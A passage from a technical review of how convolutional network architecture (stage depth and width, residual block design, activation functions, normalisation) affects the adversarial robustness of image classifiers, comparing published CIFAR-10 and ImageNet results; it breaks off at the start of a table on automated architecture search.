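*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) later dropped the law's isoperimetry assumption and required only that the data lie in a bounded region. The lower limit then becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 it is about 0.04, too small to constrain the network meaningfully. The paper also proved a limit of $n^{1/d}$ for networks of any size, but with 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions it is barely above 1.

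Peter (2026) showed in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the original rate still holds if large deviations are exponentially rare, a weaker condition than Gaussian rarity, but only when a measure of the network's complexity is at most $61n$. This measure is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters, so on CIFAR-10 the network must have fewer than 0.8 million parameters. For ResNet-18 and all the standard wide networks, which are far larger, the result gives only a limit of the order of $n\sqrt{d}/p$, or about 0.08 for WRN-28-10. The law therefore gives a reason to use networks of this size only if photographs satisfy the stronger, Gaussian-type condition.

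Having enough parameters does not guarantee a robust network. Peter cites work from 2023 showing that random-feature models, which train only the last layer, can remain non-robust no matter how large they are.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new images. Their own example of a smooth fit with about $nd$ parameters is useless for classifying new images, because it places a small bump with the right label around each training image and returns zero everywhere else.

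More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made part of this gap precise. If a network with Lipschitz constant $K$ has a training error γ below the noise level $\sigma^2$, its robust error on new data exceeds its robust training error by at least

$$\gamma - 2K\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma} - K^2\rho^2,$$

where ρ is the l-2 budget. When $K\rho$ is small, this is close to γ. A smoother network fits attacked training images better, but it cannot predict the noise in new labels. A very low robust training error is therefore compatible with poor robust accuracy on test images, as in the wide network of Mądry and colleagues.

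## Should extra capacity go into depth or width, and into which part of the network?

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ by several points in robust accuracy, depending on where the parameters are. The standard wide residual networks give all three stages the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. Since 2021, researchers have tried about a thousand other layouts. The best ones usually have a smaller last stage, and most are also deeper and narrower than the standard networks. They typically improve robust accuracy by one to three points with basic training recipes, but by less than half a point with the strongest recipe.

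### 125 ways to distribute the blocks

WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks each, written 5-5-5. In 2021, Huang and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, which gives $5^3 = 125$ networks. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training and tested them with 20-step PGD. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points. Some of these smaller networks were more robust than networks with over 80 million parameters, and the standard 5-5-5 layout ranked 45th.

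The best layout, 9-7-1, reached about 54% with 22.2 million parameters, while WRN-34-10 reached about 52% with 46.2 million. The five best layouts all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the four best had at least seven in the second. Huang and colleagues also varied one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in each of the other two. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

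They picked the best layout by its accuracy on the test images and reported only one result per layout, so the exact ranking of the top layouts means little. The finding that a short last stage works better is more reliable, because it also holds when only that stage changes.

### A narrower last stage and WRN-34-R

Making the last stage narrower works about as well as making it shorter. Huang and colleagues kept the 5-5-5 layout and tried widening factors of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in one stage at a time. Reducing the last stage's factor from 10 to 4 gave about the same robust accuracy as the 9-7-1 layout, with only 17.1 million parameters, but reducing it to 2 lowered robust accuracy. In the first two stages, robust accuracy fell as the factor dropped from 10 to 4 and then hardly changed.

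Removing the last stage entirely left the network two points below WRN-34-10, and a network with a single narrow block in that stage only matched WRN-34-10. None of the 25 combinations of the five best depth settings with the five best width settings beat the 10-10-4 widths alone.

They then multiplied the 10-10-4 widths by a constant factor.

| Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
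|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The 5-5-2 network has less than a tenth as many parameters as WRN-34-10 but is about two points more robust. Above 17 million parameters, quadrupling the size adds only 0.36 points. Other studies also found that size helps little without extra training images.

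Huang and colleagues named the 20-20-8 network WRN-34-R and compared it with WRN-34-12, which has almost as many parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R was more accurate by 0.85 points with plain adversarial training (50.03% against 49.18%) and by 1.63 with TRADES (53.46% against 51.83%). The gain was 1.27 points with MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, and 0.60 with 500,000 additional photographs. Under PGD, the attack they had used in the search, the gain with plain adversarial training was larger, at 2.26 points.

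The same change helped other designs less. Cutting the last stage to 40% of its channels raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.81 points for a VGG-11 and 0.20 points for a DenseNet-121, while also making both networks smaller.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a smaller last stage improves robustness by making the output less sensitive to the input. This can't be the whole reason, because in their own measurements narrowing the second stage also made the network less sensitive but lowered its robust accuracy.

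### Equal parameters are not equal computation

A block in the last stage has far more weights than a block in the first but requires the same computation, so moving blocks from the last stage to the first reduces the number of parameters but not the computation. The figures below follow from the numbers of blocks and channels.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications per image (billions) | Last stage's share of computation |
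|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 46.2 | 6.7 | 34% |
| Best depth layout | 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 5% |
| Narrow last stage | 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 8% |
| WRN-34-12 | 5-5-5 | 12-12-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 34% |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 20-20-8 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 8% |

The 9-7-1 network has half the parameters of WRN-34-10 but uses 14% more computation. Only the 10-10-4 network reduces both parameters and computation, which makes it the strongest result of the 2021 study. WRN-34-R uses twice as much computation as the network it was compared with, so the extra computation may explain part of its lead.

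A larger 2023 study, led by a different Huang, allows a fairer comparison. With a basic TRADES recipe and three runs per network, WRN-34-R reached 53.23% under AutoAttack and WRN-34-12 reached 51.97%, a difference of 1.26 points. WRN-46-14, which needs almost as much computation as WRN-34-R, reached 52.63%. At nearly equal computation, the lead of WRN-34-R therefore shrinks to 0.60 points, which is still several times the standard deviation between runs. WRN-46-14 also has nearly twice as many parameters as WRN-34-R.

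### The 7:3 rule

Huang's 2023 study repeated the search on a larger scale, with 343 depth layouts (2 to 11 blocks per stage) and 512 width layouts (widening factors from 4 to 20). Neither total depth nor total width correlated strongly with robust accuracy, but their distribution among the three stages mattered. Huang ranked the networks at each level of total depth or width and averaged the layouts of the best ones. This gave a ratio of 2:2:1 for the blocks in the three stages and 2:2.5:1 for the widening factors.

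The next step was to trade depth against width at a fixed amount of computation. Writing $D$ for the total number of blocks and $W$ for the sum of the three widening factors, Huang varied the depth share

$$r_D = \frac{D}{D+W}$$

from 0.3 to 0.95. Robust accuracy rose until about 0.7 and then fell quickly. This gives the rule, called RobustScaling, that blocks and widening factors should add up in a ratio of 7 to 3. With the stage ratios above, $D$ is 5 times the number of blocks in the last stage ($D_3$) and $W$ is 5.5 times that stage's widening factor ($W_3$), which gives

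$$\frac{5D_3}{5D_3+5.5W_3}=0.7, \quad\text{so}\quad D_3\approx 2.6\,W_3.$$

The available computation then determines the size of the network. For about 5 billion multiplications per image, the rule gives a layout called A1, with 14-14-7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3.

| Network | Total blocks | Sum of widening factors | Depth share $r_D$ | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications per image (billions) |
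|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 12 | 30 | 0.29 | 36.5 | 5.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | 33 | 48 | 0.41 | 266.8 | 38.8 |
| WRN-82-8 | 39 | 24 | 0.62 | 79.1 | 11.5 |
| A1 | 35 | 15 | 0.70 | 18.7 | 5.1 |

A1 needs about the same computation as WRN-28-10 but has almost three times as many blocks and half the total width. Its second stage accounts for 62% of the computation, and its last stage for only 6%.

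The depth share has no meaning outside this family of networks, because it adds blocks to widening factors. One unit of widening is 16 channels in the first stage, 32 in the second and 64 in the third only because the thin ResNets of 2015 had those widths. If the original design had been twice as wide, every widening factor would be half as large, and the share would be 0.44 for WRN-28-10 and 0.82 for A1 with no change to either network. Counting convolutions instead of blocks would also change the share. However depth and width are counted, robust accuracy at this amount of computation was highest in networks far deeper and narrower than WRN-28-10.

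With the ordinary basic block, A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs nearly 8 times as much computation. It was about as robust as WRN-34-R. The comparison with WRN-70-16 makes A1 look especially good because making a network larger adds so little robustness under the basic recipe without extra images. Huang puts the usual gain from the rule at about two points.

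### Networks with four stages

ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50 usually have four stages, so the stage ratios for CIFAR networks do not apply to them directly. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared networks with three to six stages, each with about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. To save time, they trained on ImageNet with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues. They tested with ten steps of PGD, and the results below are for a budget of 4/255.

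The best three-stage and four-stage networks were almost equal, at 33.24% and 33.33%. The best five-stage network reached 29.88%, and the only six-stage network reached 20.00%. Later stages have so many channels that the six-stage network had room for just one block in each stage.

ResNet-50 has 3-4-6-3 blocks and reached 30.43%. The best layout was 5-8-13-1, which again has a very short last stage. The same pattern appears in the averages for all 23 four-stage networks in the depth experiment.

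| Blocks in the last stage | Number of networks | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 32.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 29.9% |

Peng and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed, so shortening the last stage usually left room for more blocks elsewhere, which increased the computation. In ResNet-50, an ordinary block takes about 0.22 billion multiplications in any stage. The 5-8-13-1 layout has 27 blocks instead of 16, which raises the total from about 4.1 to 6.5 billion. But more computation cannot explain the whole pattern, because a 1-1-15-1 network with 18 blocks was exactly as robust (31.45%) as a 10-6-5-3 network with 24.

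They also made the 5-8-13-1 layout deeper and narrower while keeping the number of parameters the same. Robust accuracy rose with depth until training failed through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to PGD. The training method may therefore partly explain the depth limit they found, since training with multi-step attacks makes this failure much less likely.

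Adding depth was not always the best use of extra parameters. At 46 million parameters, a deeper network beat a wider one by 0.63 points (42.06% against 41.43%). At 104 million, widening the 46-million-parameter network gave 43.81%, while two deeper alternatives gave 43.09% and 42.85%. All of these networks had the same changes to the first layers and the blocks.

### The width-depth ratio

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, proposed a measure that works for any number of stages. For a network with $n$ stages, it is

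$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ the number of channels in its 3-by-3 convolutions, not the widening factor. The formula leaves out the last stage because the earlier studies had found that it should be small. Peng and colleagues trained randomly chosen layouts with three to six stages on ImageNet and looked at the most robust tenth under each of three attack budgets. The ratios common to all three groups ran from 7.5 to 13.5. Robust accuracy fell as the ratio rose, while training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero.

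ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, and the standard CIFAR networks are also far outside the range. For example, WRN-28-10 has 160 and 320 channels in its first two stages and four blocks in each, so its ratio is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{160}{4}+\frac{320}{4}\right)=60.$$

The ratio is 35 for WRN-70-16 and 15 for WRN-82-8. A1's ratio of 11 is inside the range, although Huang derived that layout using a different dataset and training method.

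On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 from 30.59% to 33.87% by changing its layout while keeping about the same number of parameters. They trained each version three times, and the standard deviations were 0.15 points or less. The new layout provided 3.28 points of their total gain of 9.06, and the rest came from changes to the first layers and the blocks.

The exact limits of the range, 7.5 to 13.5, are doubtful because Peng and colleagues seem to have counted channels inconsistently. Their largest ImageNet network has the same size and accuracy as the largest one in *RobArch*. *RobArch* specifies 128 channels, split into two groups, for the network's first-stage 3-by-3 convolutions, but *Robust Principles* lists only 64. Counting all the channels would double the ratio of the modified ResNet-50 from 9 to about 18. That is still well below 32, so the preference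 for deeper and narrower networks holds.

### Agreement and conflict between the studies

The four studies used different conditions in their searches.

| Study | Images | Training | Attack | Runs per network | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | PGD, 20 steps | One reported | Parameters, in the final comparison |
| Huang, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | TRADES | Several | Several | Computation |
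| Peng and colleagues, *RobArch* | ImageNet | Single-step attack | PGD, 10 steps | One reported | Parameters |
| Peng and colleagues, *Robust Principles* | ImageNet | Single-step attack | PGD, 10 steps | Three for the final layout | Parameters |

The studies all support a smaller last stage, which is good evidence given how much they differ otherwise. They differ on how to shrink it. The 2021 study supports removing channels, and Huang's rule removes both channels and blocks. In *Robust Principles*, the CIFAR networks keep the usual doubling of channels from stage to stage and lose only blocks. The modified WRN-28-10, for instance, has 14, 16 and 3 blocks in its three stages and a widening factor of 8 throughout.

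The evidence for more depth is less uniform. WRN-34-R is a wide and shallow network, with a depth share of 0.24 and a width-depth ratio of 96. Both values are further from the later recommendations than those of WRN-34-12, yet WRN-34-R is more robust. Its smaller last stage may outweigh its unfavourable shape. The failed combinations in the 2021 study are not evidence against depth either, because Huang and colleagues kept a widening factor of 10 in the first two stages and never narrowed them in exchange for more blocks.

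DeepMind's 2020 grid of wide residual networks includes a cleaner test of depth against width. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 both have about 146 million parameters, need about 21 billion multiplications per image, and use the standard uniform layout. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust when trained without additional photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them. Both differences are larger than the usual variation between runs in that study, so the advantage of depth is probably real but modest.

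### Smaller gains with stronger training

Most of these searches used short, basic training recipes. The next table shows how much the modified CIFAR-10 networks gained under AutoAttack when the recipe improved. A4 is the largest layout from Huang's rule and needs about as much computation as WRN-70-16. The modified networks also have redesigned blocks, so depth and width account for only part of each gain.

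| Networks | Training | Standard | Modified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 and A1 | Basic TRADES | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.76 |
| WRN-28-10 and A1 | Stronger recipe, no extra images | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.89 |
| WRN-28-10 and A1 | Stronger recipe, 500,000 photographs | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.90 |
| WRN-70-16 and A4 | Basic TRADES | 52.80% | 56.29% | 3.49 |
| WRN-70-16 and A4 | Stronger recipe, no extra images | 60.07% | 61.10% | 1.03 |
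| WRN-70-16 and Peng's version | Plain adversarial training | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 and Peng's version | 1 million synthetic images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 and Peng's version | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

For the stronger recipes, Huang compared the new networks with other groups' published results. Small differences in training may therefore affect those rows, but the decline is still clear for all three pairs. Better training and more data seem to provide some of the same improvement as a better layout.

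The modified WRN-28-10 in *Robust Principles* may look like an exception partly because its baseline was low. With one million synthetic images, it gained 3.45 points, almost as much as with plain adversarial training. Peng and colleagues' unmodified WRN-28-10 reached only 61.66%, while Wang and colleagues had reported 63.35% with the same number of synthetic images, batch size and number of epochs. The gain over Wang and colleagues' figure is 1.76 points. With the basic TRADES recipe, the modified network gained only 0.31 points.

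The final gain of 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%, is too small to show that the new layout is better. It is less than the half-point standard error of a single CIFAR-10 result, although testing both networks on the same images reduces that uncertainty. Peng and colleagues matched the two networks' parameter counts but not their computation. With 30, 31 and 10 blocks at the usual resolutions, their network needs about 60 billion multiplications per image, compared with 38.8 billion for WRN-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, at this level of robustness, ten times the training compute would add about three points. At that rate, the extra computation alone could add about half a point.

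### Reasons for keeping the standard layout

Bartoldson and colleagues knew of the improvement to 71.07% when they planned their scaling study, but they chose the standard wide residual network because it was so widely used for this problem. This was reasonable, since a new layout would have made their results harder to compare with earlier ones for a gain of at most 0.38 points.

Speed and memory use, which a count of multiplications does not measure, may also discourage researchers from using the deeper layouts. A1 has 74 convolutional layers by the WRN naming rule, compared with 28 in WRN-28-10, and many narrow layers run less efficiently on graphics processors than fewer wide ones. Training also requires storing layer outputs, and the 3-by-3 convolutions in A1 produce about 1.8 times as many output values as those in WRN-28-10 because more of them work at high resolution.

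Researchers can also make a network deeper and narrower while keeping the standard layout. WRN-82-8, which Bartoldson and colleagues selected for its size rather than its shape, has a depth share of 0.62, close to Huang's optimum. It reached 71.59% using less than a fifth as much computation per image as Peng and colleagues' modified WRN-70-16. But it was also trained on more and better synthetic images, so its shape may have contributed little to that result. A fair test would train WRN-82-8 and a wider, shallower network of the same size and computation on the same images.

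## Which details of the residual block matter?

Networks with the same layout and computation but different blocks can differ by several points in robust accuracy. In the most detailed comparison, Huang kept the layout of WRN-70-16, changed only the blocks, and raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.78% to 60.48%. More than half of that gain came from splitting one convolution into a chain of smaller ones. Results for activation functions and normalisation are less consistent because they depend on the training recipe. A few unusual components appear to add several points only because they disrupt the standard attack.

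### Skip connections

All the standard networks have shortcuts, also called skip connections. Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, compared small residual networks with chain networks that had the same number of parameters but no shortcuts. They trained both on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with FGSM. Among the thinnest networks, with four channels in the first stage, the residual version was consistently more robust. With eight channels, the chain version did better at two of the depths tested.

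Cazenavette and colleagues base their explanation on sparse coding, which describes a signal as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. A ReLU layer approximates this description, which is less sensitive to noise if the patterns overlap little. The researchers treat the whole network as one large dictionary and note that shortcuts and additional layers lower the minimum possible overlap between its patterns.

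The experiment is only weak evidence about the standard networks, which are far larger and are usually adversarially trained. The experiment also used FGSM, a weak attack. The deeper chain networks were hard to train, so shortcuts may have helped simply by making training work.

Bounds on sensitivity do not settle the question either. Suppose the convolutions in a block stretch their input by at most a factor $a$. A chain of $L$ such blocks then stretches a perturbation by at most $a^L$, and a residual network by at most

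$$(1+a)^L,$$

because each shortcut adds the unchanged input. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) concludes that the bound grows more slowly with depth in a residual network than in a VGG. But for the same $a$, the residual bound is the larger one. It is smaller only if training gives the residual network much smaller weights, which is plausible because its blocks only need to make small corrections. With 33 blocks, as in WRN-70-16, $a=0.1$ gives a bound of about 23. A chain with $a=0.1$ would lose the signal entirely, and one with $a=2$ has a bound of about 8.6 billion.

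### Pre-activation and the type of block

Huang compared pre-activation with the original order in networks with 4 to 11 blocks per stage and widening factors from 10 to 16. Pre-activation made networks with basic blocks substantially more robust. Among networks with bottleneck blocks, only the larger ones improved, and only slightly. Wide residual networks already use pre-activation. ResNet-18 uses basic blocks with the original order, but Huang did not test networks that small.

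The study also included the inverted bottleneck, which widens the channels between its two 1-by-1 convolutions instead of narrowing them. This block was not the best choice at any network size. Basic blocks did better in the smaller networks and bottleneck blocks in the larger ones, so the usual basic block suits WRN-28-10 better than WRN-70-16.

### RobustResBlock

Huang then added three components to the bottleneck block. The first is a grouped convolution, which splits the channels into $g$ groups and filters each group separately. It uses $9ab/g$ weights instead of $9ab$, so the network can have more channels without more weights.

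The second is a hierarchical convolution, which also splits the channels but feeds each group's output into the next group before filtering that group. In the usual design, the first group passes through unfiltered, so with eight groups a signal goes through up to seven 3-by-3 convolutions within one block. The third, residual squeeze-and-excitation, rescales whole channels.

The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another in networks the size of WRN-70-16. All use pre-activation and the basic TRADES recipe, and each needs about 39 billion multiplications per image.

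| Block | Parameters (millions) | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | C&W, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck | 265 | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% | 32.08% |
| + grouped convolution | 265 | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% | 31.63% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 262 | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% | 33.46% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% | 33.88% |

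The hierarchical convolution contributed 1.98 of the 3.70 points gained under PGD on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the switch to the bottleneck block added the most, 2.32 points. Grouping alone had almost no effect under PGD, and it made networks with basic blocks less robust. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were below 0.3 points, so the larger steps are reliable. Each step builds on the previous ones, so a different order might divide the gain differently.

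Huang does not explain why hierarchical convolutions help. They make each block deeper and its filters narrower, which fits the general preference for deep, narrow networks. They also let a block combine information from a wider area, but that alone is probably not why they help. Huang trained all 64 combinations of 3-by-3, 5-by-5, 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 filters in the three stages and found no general benefit from larger filters. Larger filters helped noticeably only after Huang enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels, and robust accuracy was lower at that size than at the original.

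The complete design, RobustResBlock, keeps ReLU and batch normalisation. RobustResNet-A4 combines this block with Huang's depth and width rule and reaches 60.26% under PGD, about the same as the model in the last row of the table. At this size, the layout rule adds no PGD robustness to the new block, but it reduces the parameters from 270 million to 147 million.

The gain also depends on the training loss. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network with both changes, beats WRN-28-10 under PGD by 5.18 points with plain adversarial training, 2.84 with TRADES and 1.65 with MART.

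### The disagreement over squeeze-and-excitation

Squeeze-and-excitation lets a network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. It averages each channel over all positions, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and obtains a factor $s_c$ between 0 and 1 for each channel $c$. It then multiplies the channel $u_c$ by that factor:

$$u_c \;\rightarrow\; s_c\,u_c.$$

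The small network has a hidden layer with $1/r$ as many units as there are channels, where $r$ is the reduction ratio.

In Huang's large bottleneck network, the standard version with $r=16$ lowered PGD accuracy by 0.62 points. Huang suspected that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much, and added a shortcut around it. The result is

$$u_c + s_c\,u_c = (1+s_c)\,u_c,$$

so the factor now lies between 1 and 2 and no channel can disappear. This residual version raised PGD accuracy by 0.28 to 0.49 points in the plain bottleneck block and by 1.00 in the complete one.

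Peng and colleagues found that the standard version of squeeze-and-excitation, with $r=4$, raised the PGD accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 2.05 points. They suspected that Huang's ratio was too high, and tested six ratios in a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the change from the same network without squeeze-and-excitation.

| Reduction ratio | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
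| 2 | +3.13 | +0.76 | +0.84 |
| 4 | +2.93 | +0.75 | +0.88 |
| 8 | +2.66 | +0.73 | +0.75 |
| 16 | +1.15 | +0.51 | +0.40 |
| 32 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 64 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

High ratios hurt here, but the ratio cannot explain the disagreement. At the same ratio, $r=16$, PGD accuracy rose by 0.40 points in this network and fell by 0.62 in Huang's. The position inside the block cannot explain it either, because Huang's network lost 0.39 points with the component directly after the 3-by-3 convolution, where Peng and colleagues put it.

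The two setups still differ in several ways, any of which could reverse an effect of half a point. Huang trained a bottleneck network of 265 million parameters with TRADES, while Peng and colleagues trained a basic-block network of 27 million parameters with plain adversarial training. Peng and colleagues also call Huang's additional shortcut unnecessary, but they infer this from the table above, not from a test of the residual version.

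### The first layers

Peng and colleagues also studied the stem, which consists of the layers before the first residual block. The stem of ResNet-50 halves the resolution of an ImageNet image twice. Moving the second halving into the first residual block raised PGD accuracy from 30.59% to 33.08%. A stem that cuts the image into separate 4-by-4 patches, as some transformers do, reached 31.68%. Accuracy rose steadily as the patches overlapped more, up to 33.20% when a patch started at every pixel.

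Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.47 points and only about 10,000 parameters. These changes add computation because more of the work happens at high resolution. Their gains also overlap with those from other improvements. After Peng and colleagues had changed the network's depth and width, halving the resolution later and widening the stem together added 1.03 points.

The CIFAR networks already keep full resolution in the stem, so only the advice on width could apply to them. Peng and colleagues use 96 channels in the stem of their modified wide residual networks, instead of the usual 16.

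### Activation functions

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Smooth alternatives include softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, and SiLU, also called Swish:

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A smooth activation function should help adversarial training because its gradients change gradually, which lets the attack find more harmful changes to the image during training and makes the weight updates more accurate. Results on ImageNet support this argument, but results on CIFAR-10 disagree on whether SiLU helps. The table draws on *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026).

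| Study | Network | Additional images | SiLU compared with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | No | +0.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | Yes | +1.13 |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18 | No | +0.5 |
| *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* | ResNet-18 | Yes | −2.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | No | −3.3 |

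The effects of other smooth activation functions are no more predictable. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), which argued for smoothness on ImageNet, reports that on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, softplus added 2.3 points and GELU, a close relative of SiLU, added 0.7. SiLU did significantly worse than ReLU, and its error on the training images was 4.1 points higher, so overfitting was not the cause. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 and gained 0.72 points under PGD with softplus but lost 1.37 with GELU.

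Huang's experiments suggest that much of the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the training recipe. With 100 epochs of basic TRADES training, smooth functions did not beat ReLU in most cases, even after Huang tuned the weight decay for each function. With 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging, SiLU did better than ReLU. One reason may be that SiLU slows overfitting, which matters more in long training than in a short run that stops early. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18 had an overfitting gap of 0.5 points with SiLU and 3.1 points with LiSHT, a smooth function that curves more sharply.

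### Weight decay on the normalisation parameters

Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Huang found that smooth activations work well only if it leaves out the parameters of batch normalisation. That operation turns a value $h$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{v+c}} + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the channel over the batch, $c$ is a small constant, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $b$.

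The likely reason is that weight decay pushes $\gamma$ towards zero. This does little harm with ReLU, because shrinking its input only shrinks its output in proportion, and later layers can undo that. But SiLU is almost linear around zero, so a small $\gamma$ keeps its inputs in that region and makes the network nearly linear, which reduces its capacity.

The same reasoning helps to interpret the results of Yu and colleagues. They varied the sharpness $\alpha$ in

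$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

whose largest second derivative, a measure of curvature, is $\alpha/2$. SiLU has $\alpha=1$, and ReLU is the limit as $\alpha$ grows. Robustness peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10, with different datasets, networks and training methods. At a curvature of 7, their ResNet-18 reached 54.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU. Yu and colleagues explain that too little curvature makes the network almost linear, while too much makes the loss change sharply as the weights change.

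However, $\sigma_\alpha(x)$ equals $\text{SiLU}(\alpha x)/\alpha$, so a network with batch normalisation can turn one function into the other by changing $\gamma$, $b$ and the weights that follow. Since both networks can represent the same classifiers, the difference of 6.7 points must come from training, which depends on settings such as the starting value of $\gamma$ and its weight decay. The best curvature may well change with those settings. Yu and colleagues also trained each setting only once, although two related families of functions gave almost the same peak.

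Experiments with learnable activations support the same conclusion. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* tests a version of SiLU in which $\alpha$ is learned during training. When trained with additional images, it beat ReLU by 1.9 points, while ordinary SiLU was 2.5 points behind.

Weight decay matters even with ReLU. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, about twice the gain from Huang's entire block redesign. Published methods have used values from 0.0001 to 0.0005, so a comparison of two blocks is convincing only if both use a suitable value.

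### The dispute over batch normalisation

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues argued for removing batch normalisation. In their account, forcing every channel to the same mean and variance discards information about how far apart images are. Batch normalisation also makes each image's representation depend on the other images in its training batch. Stacking many such layers can mix up classes that were originally well separated.

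Two networks trained on unmodified CIFAR-10 images were more robust to PGD attacks without batch normalisation. An eight-layer VGG reached 52.9% robust accuracy without it and 35.7% with it. WRN-28-10 reached 20.3% without it and 14.9% with it. The WRN-28-10 without batch normalisation used Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights that keeps training stable. Both networks had about one percentage point lower clean accuracy without batch normalisation.

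These figures are surprisingly high for networks without adversarial training, probably because the attack budget was smaller than usual. Galloway and colleagues rescaled the images to unit variance, so their budget of 0.03 probably corresponds to only about 2/255 on the usual scale.

Batch normalisation looks much better under adversarial training. Huang compared it with instance normalisation, which normalises each channel of each image separately. Batch normalisation led by 51.43% to 49.34% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and by 16.25% to 8.18% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Group normalisation, which averages over groups of channels within one image, came close to batch normalisation and led it by 55.82% to 55.36% under PGD on CIFAR-10. Huang did not include networks without normalisation, so the comparison does not directly test the claim of Galloway and colleagues. The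 two findings can both be true, since Galloway and colleagues studied ordinary training and small perturbations, while Huang studied adversarial training and the standard budget.

Adversarial training also requires choosing whether batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics or the running averages used at test time while the attack runs. Pang and colleagues found that running averages raised the clean accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 1.31 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.26. On ResNet-18, both rose, by 0.96 and 0.24 points. The choice affects clean accuracy more than robustness, but different choices make results harder to compare across papers.

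*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removes batch normalisation from ResNet-18 because batch normalisation undoes delayed robustness, a rise in robustness that appears late in very long training without attacks. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, does not prevent this rise. The experiments use a budget of 0.0025, less than a tenth of the usual benchmark's 8/255, so they provide little evidence about robustness on that benchmark.

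### Automated architecture search

Researchers can use a program to search for a good block instead of testing components by hand. The program chooses the operations and connections in a small unit, called a cell, which the final network repeats many times. Huang retrained three networks designed this way with basic TRADES, at about the same computation as WRN-28-10.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
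|---|---|---|---|
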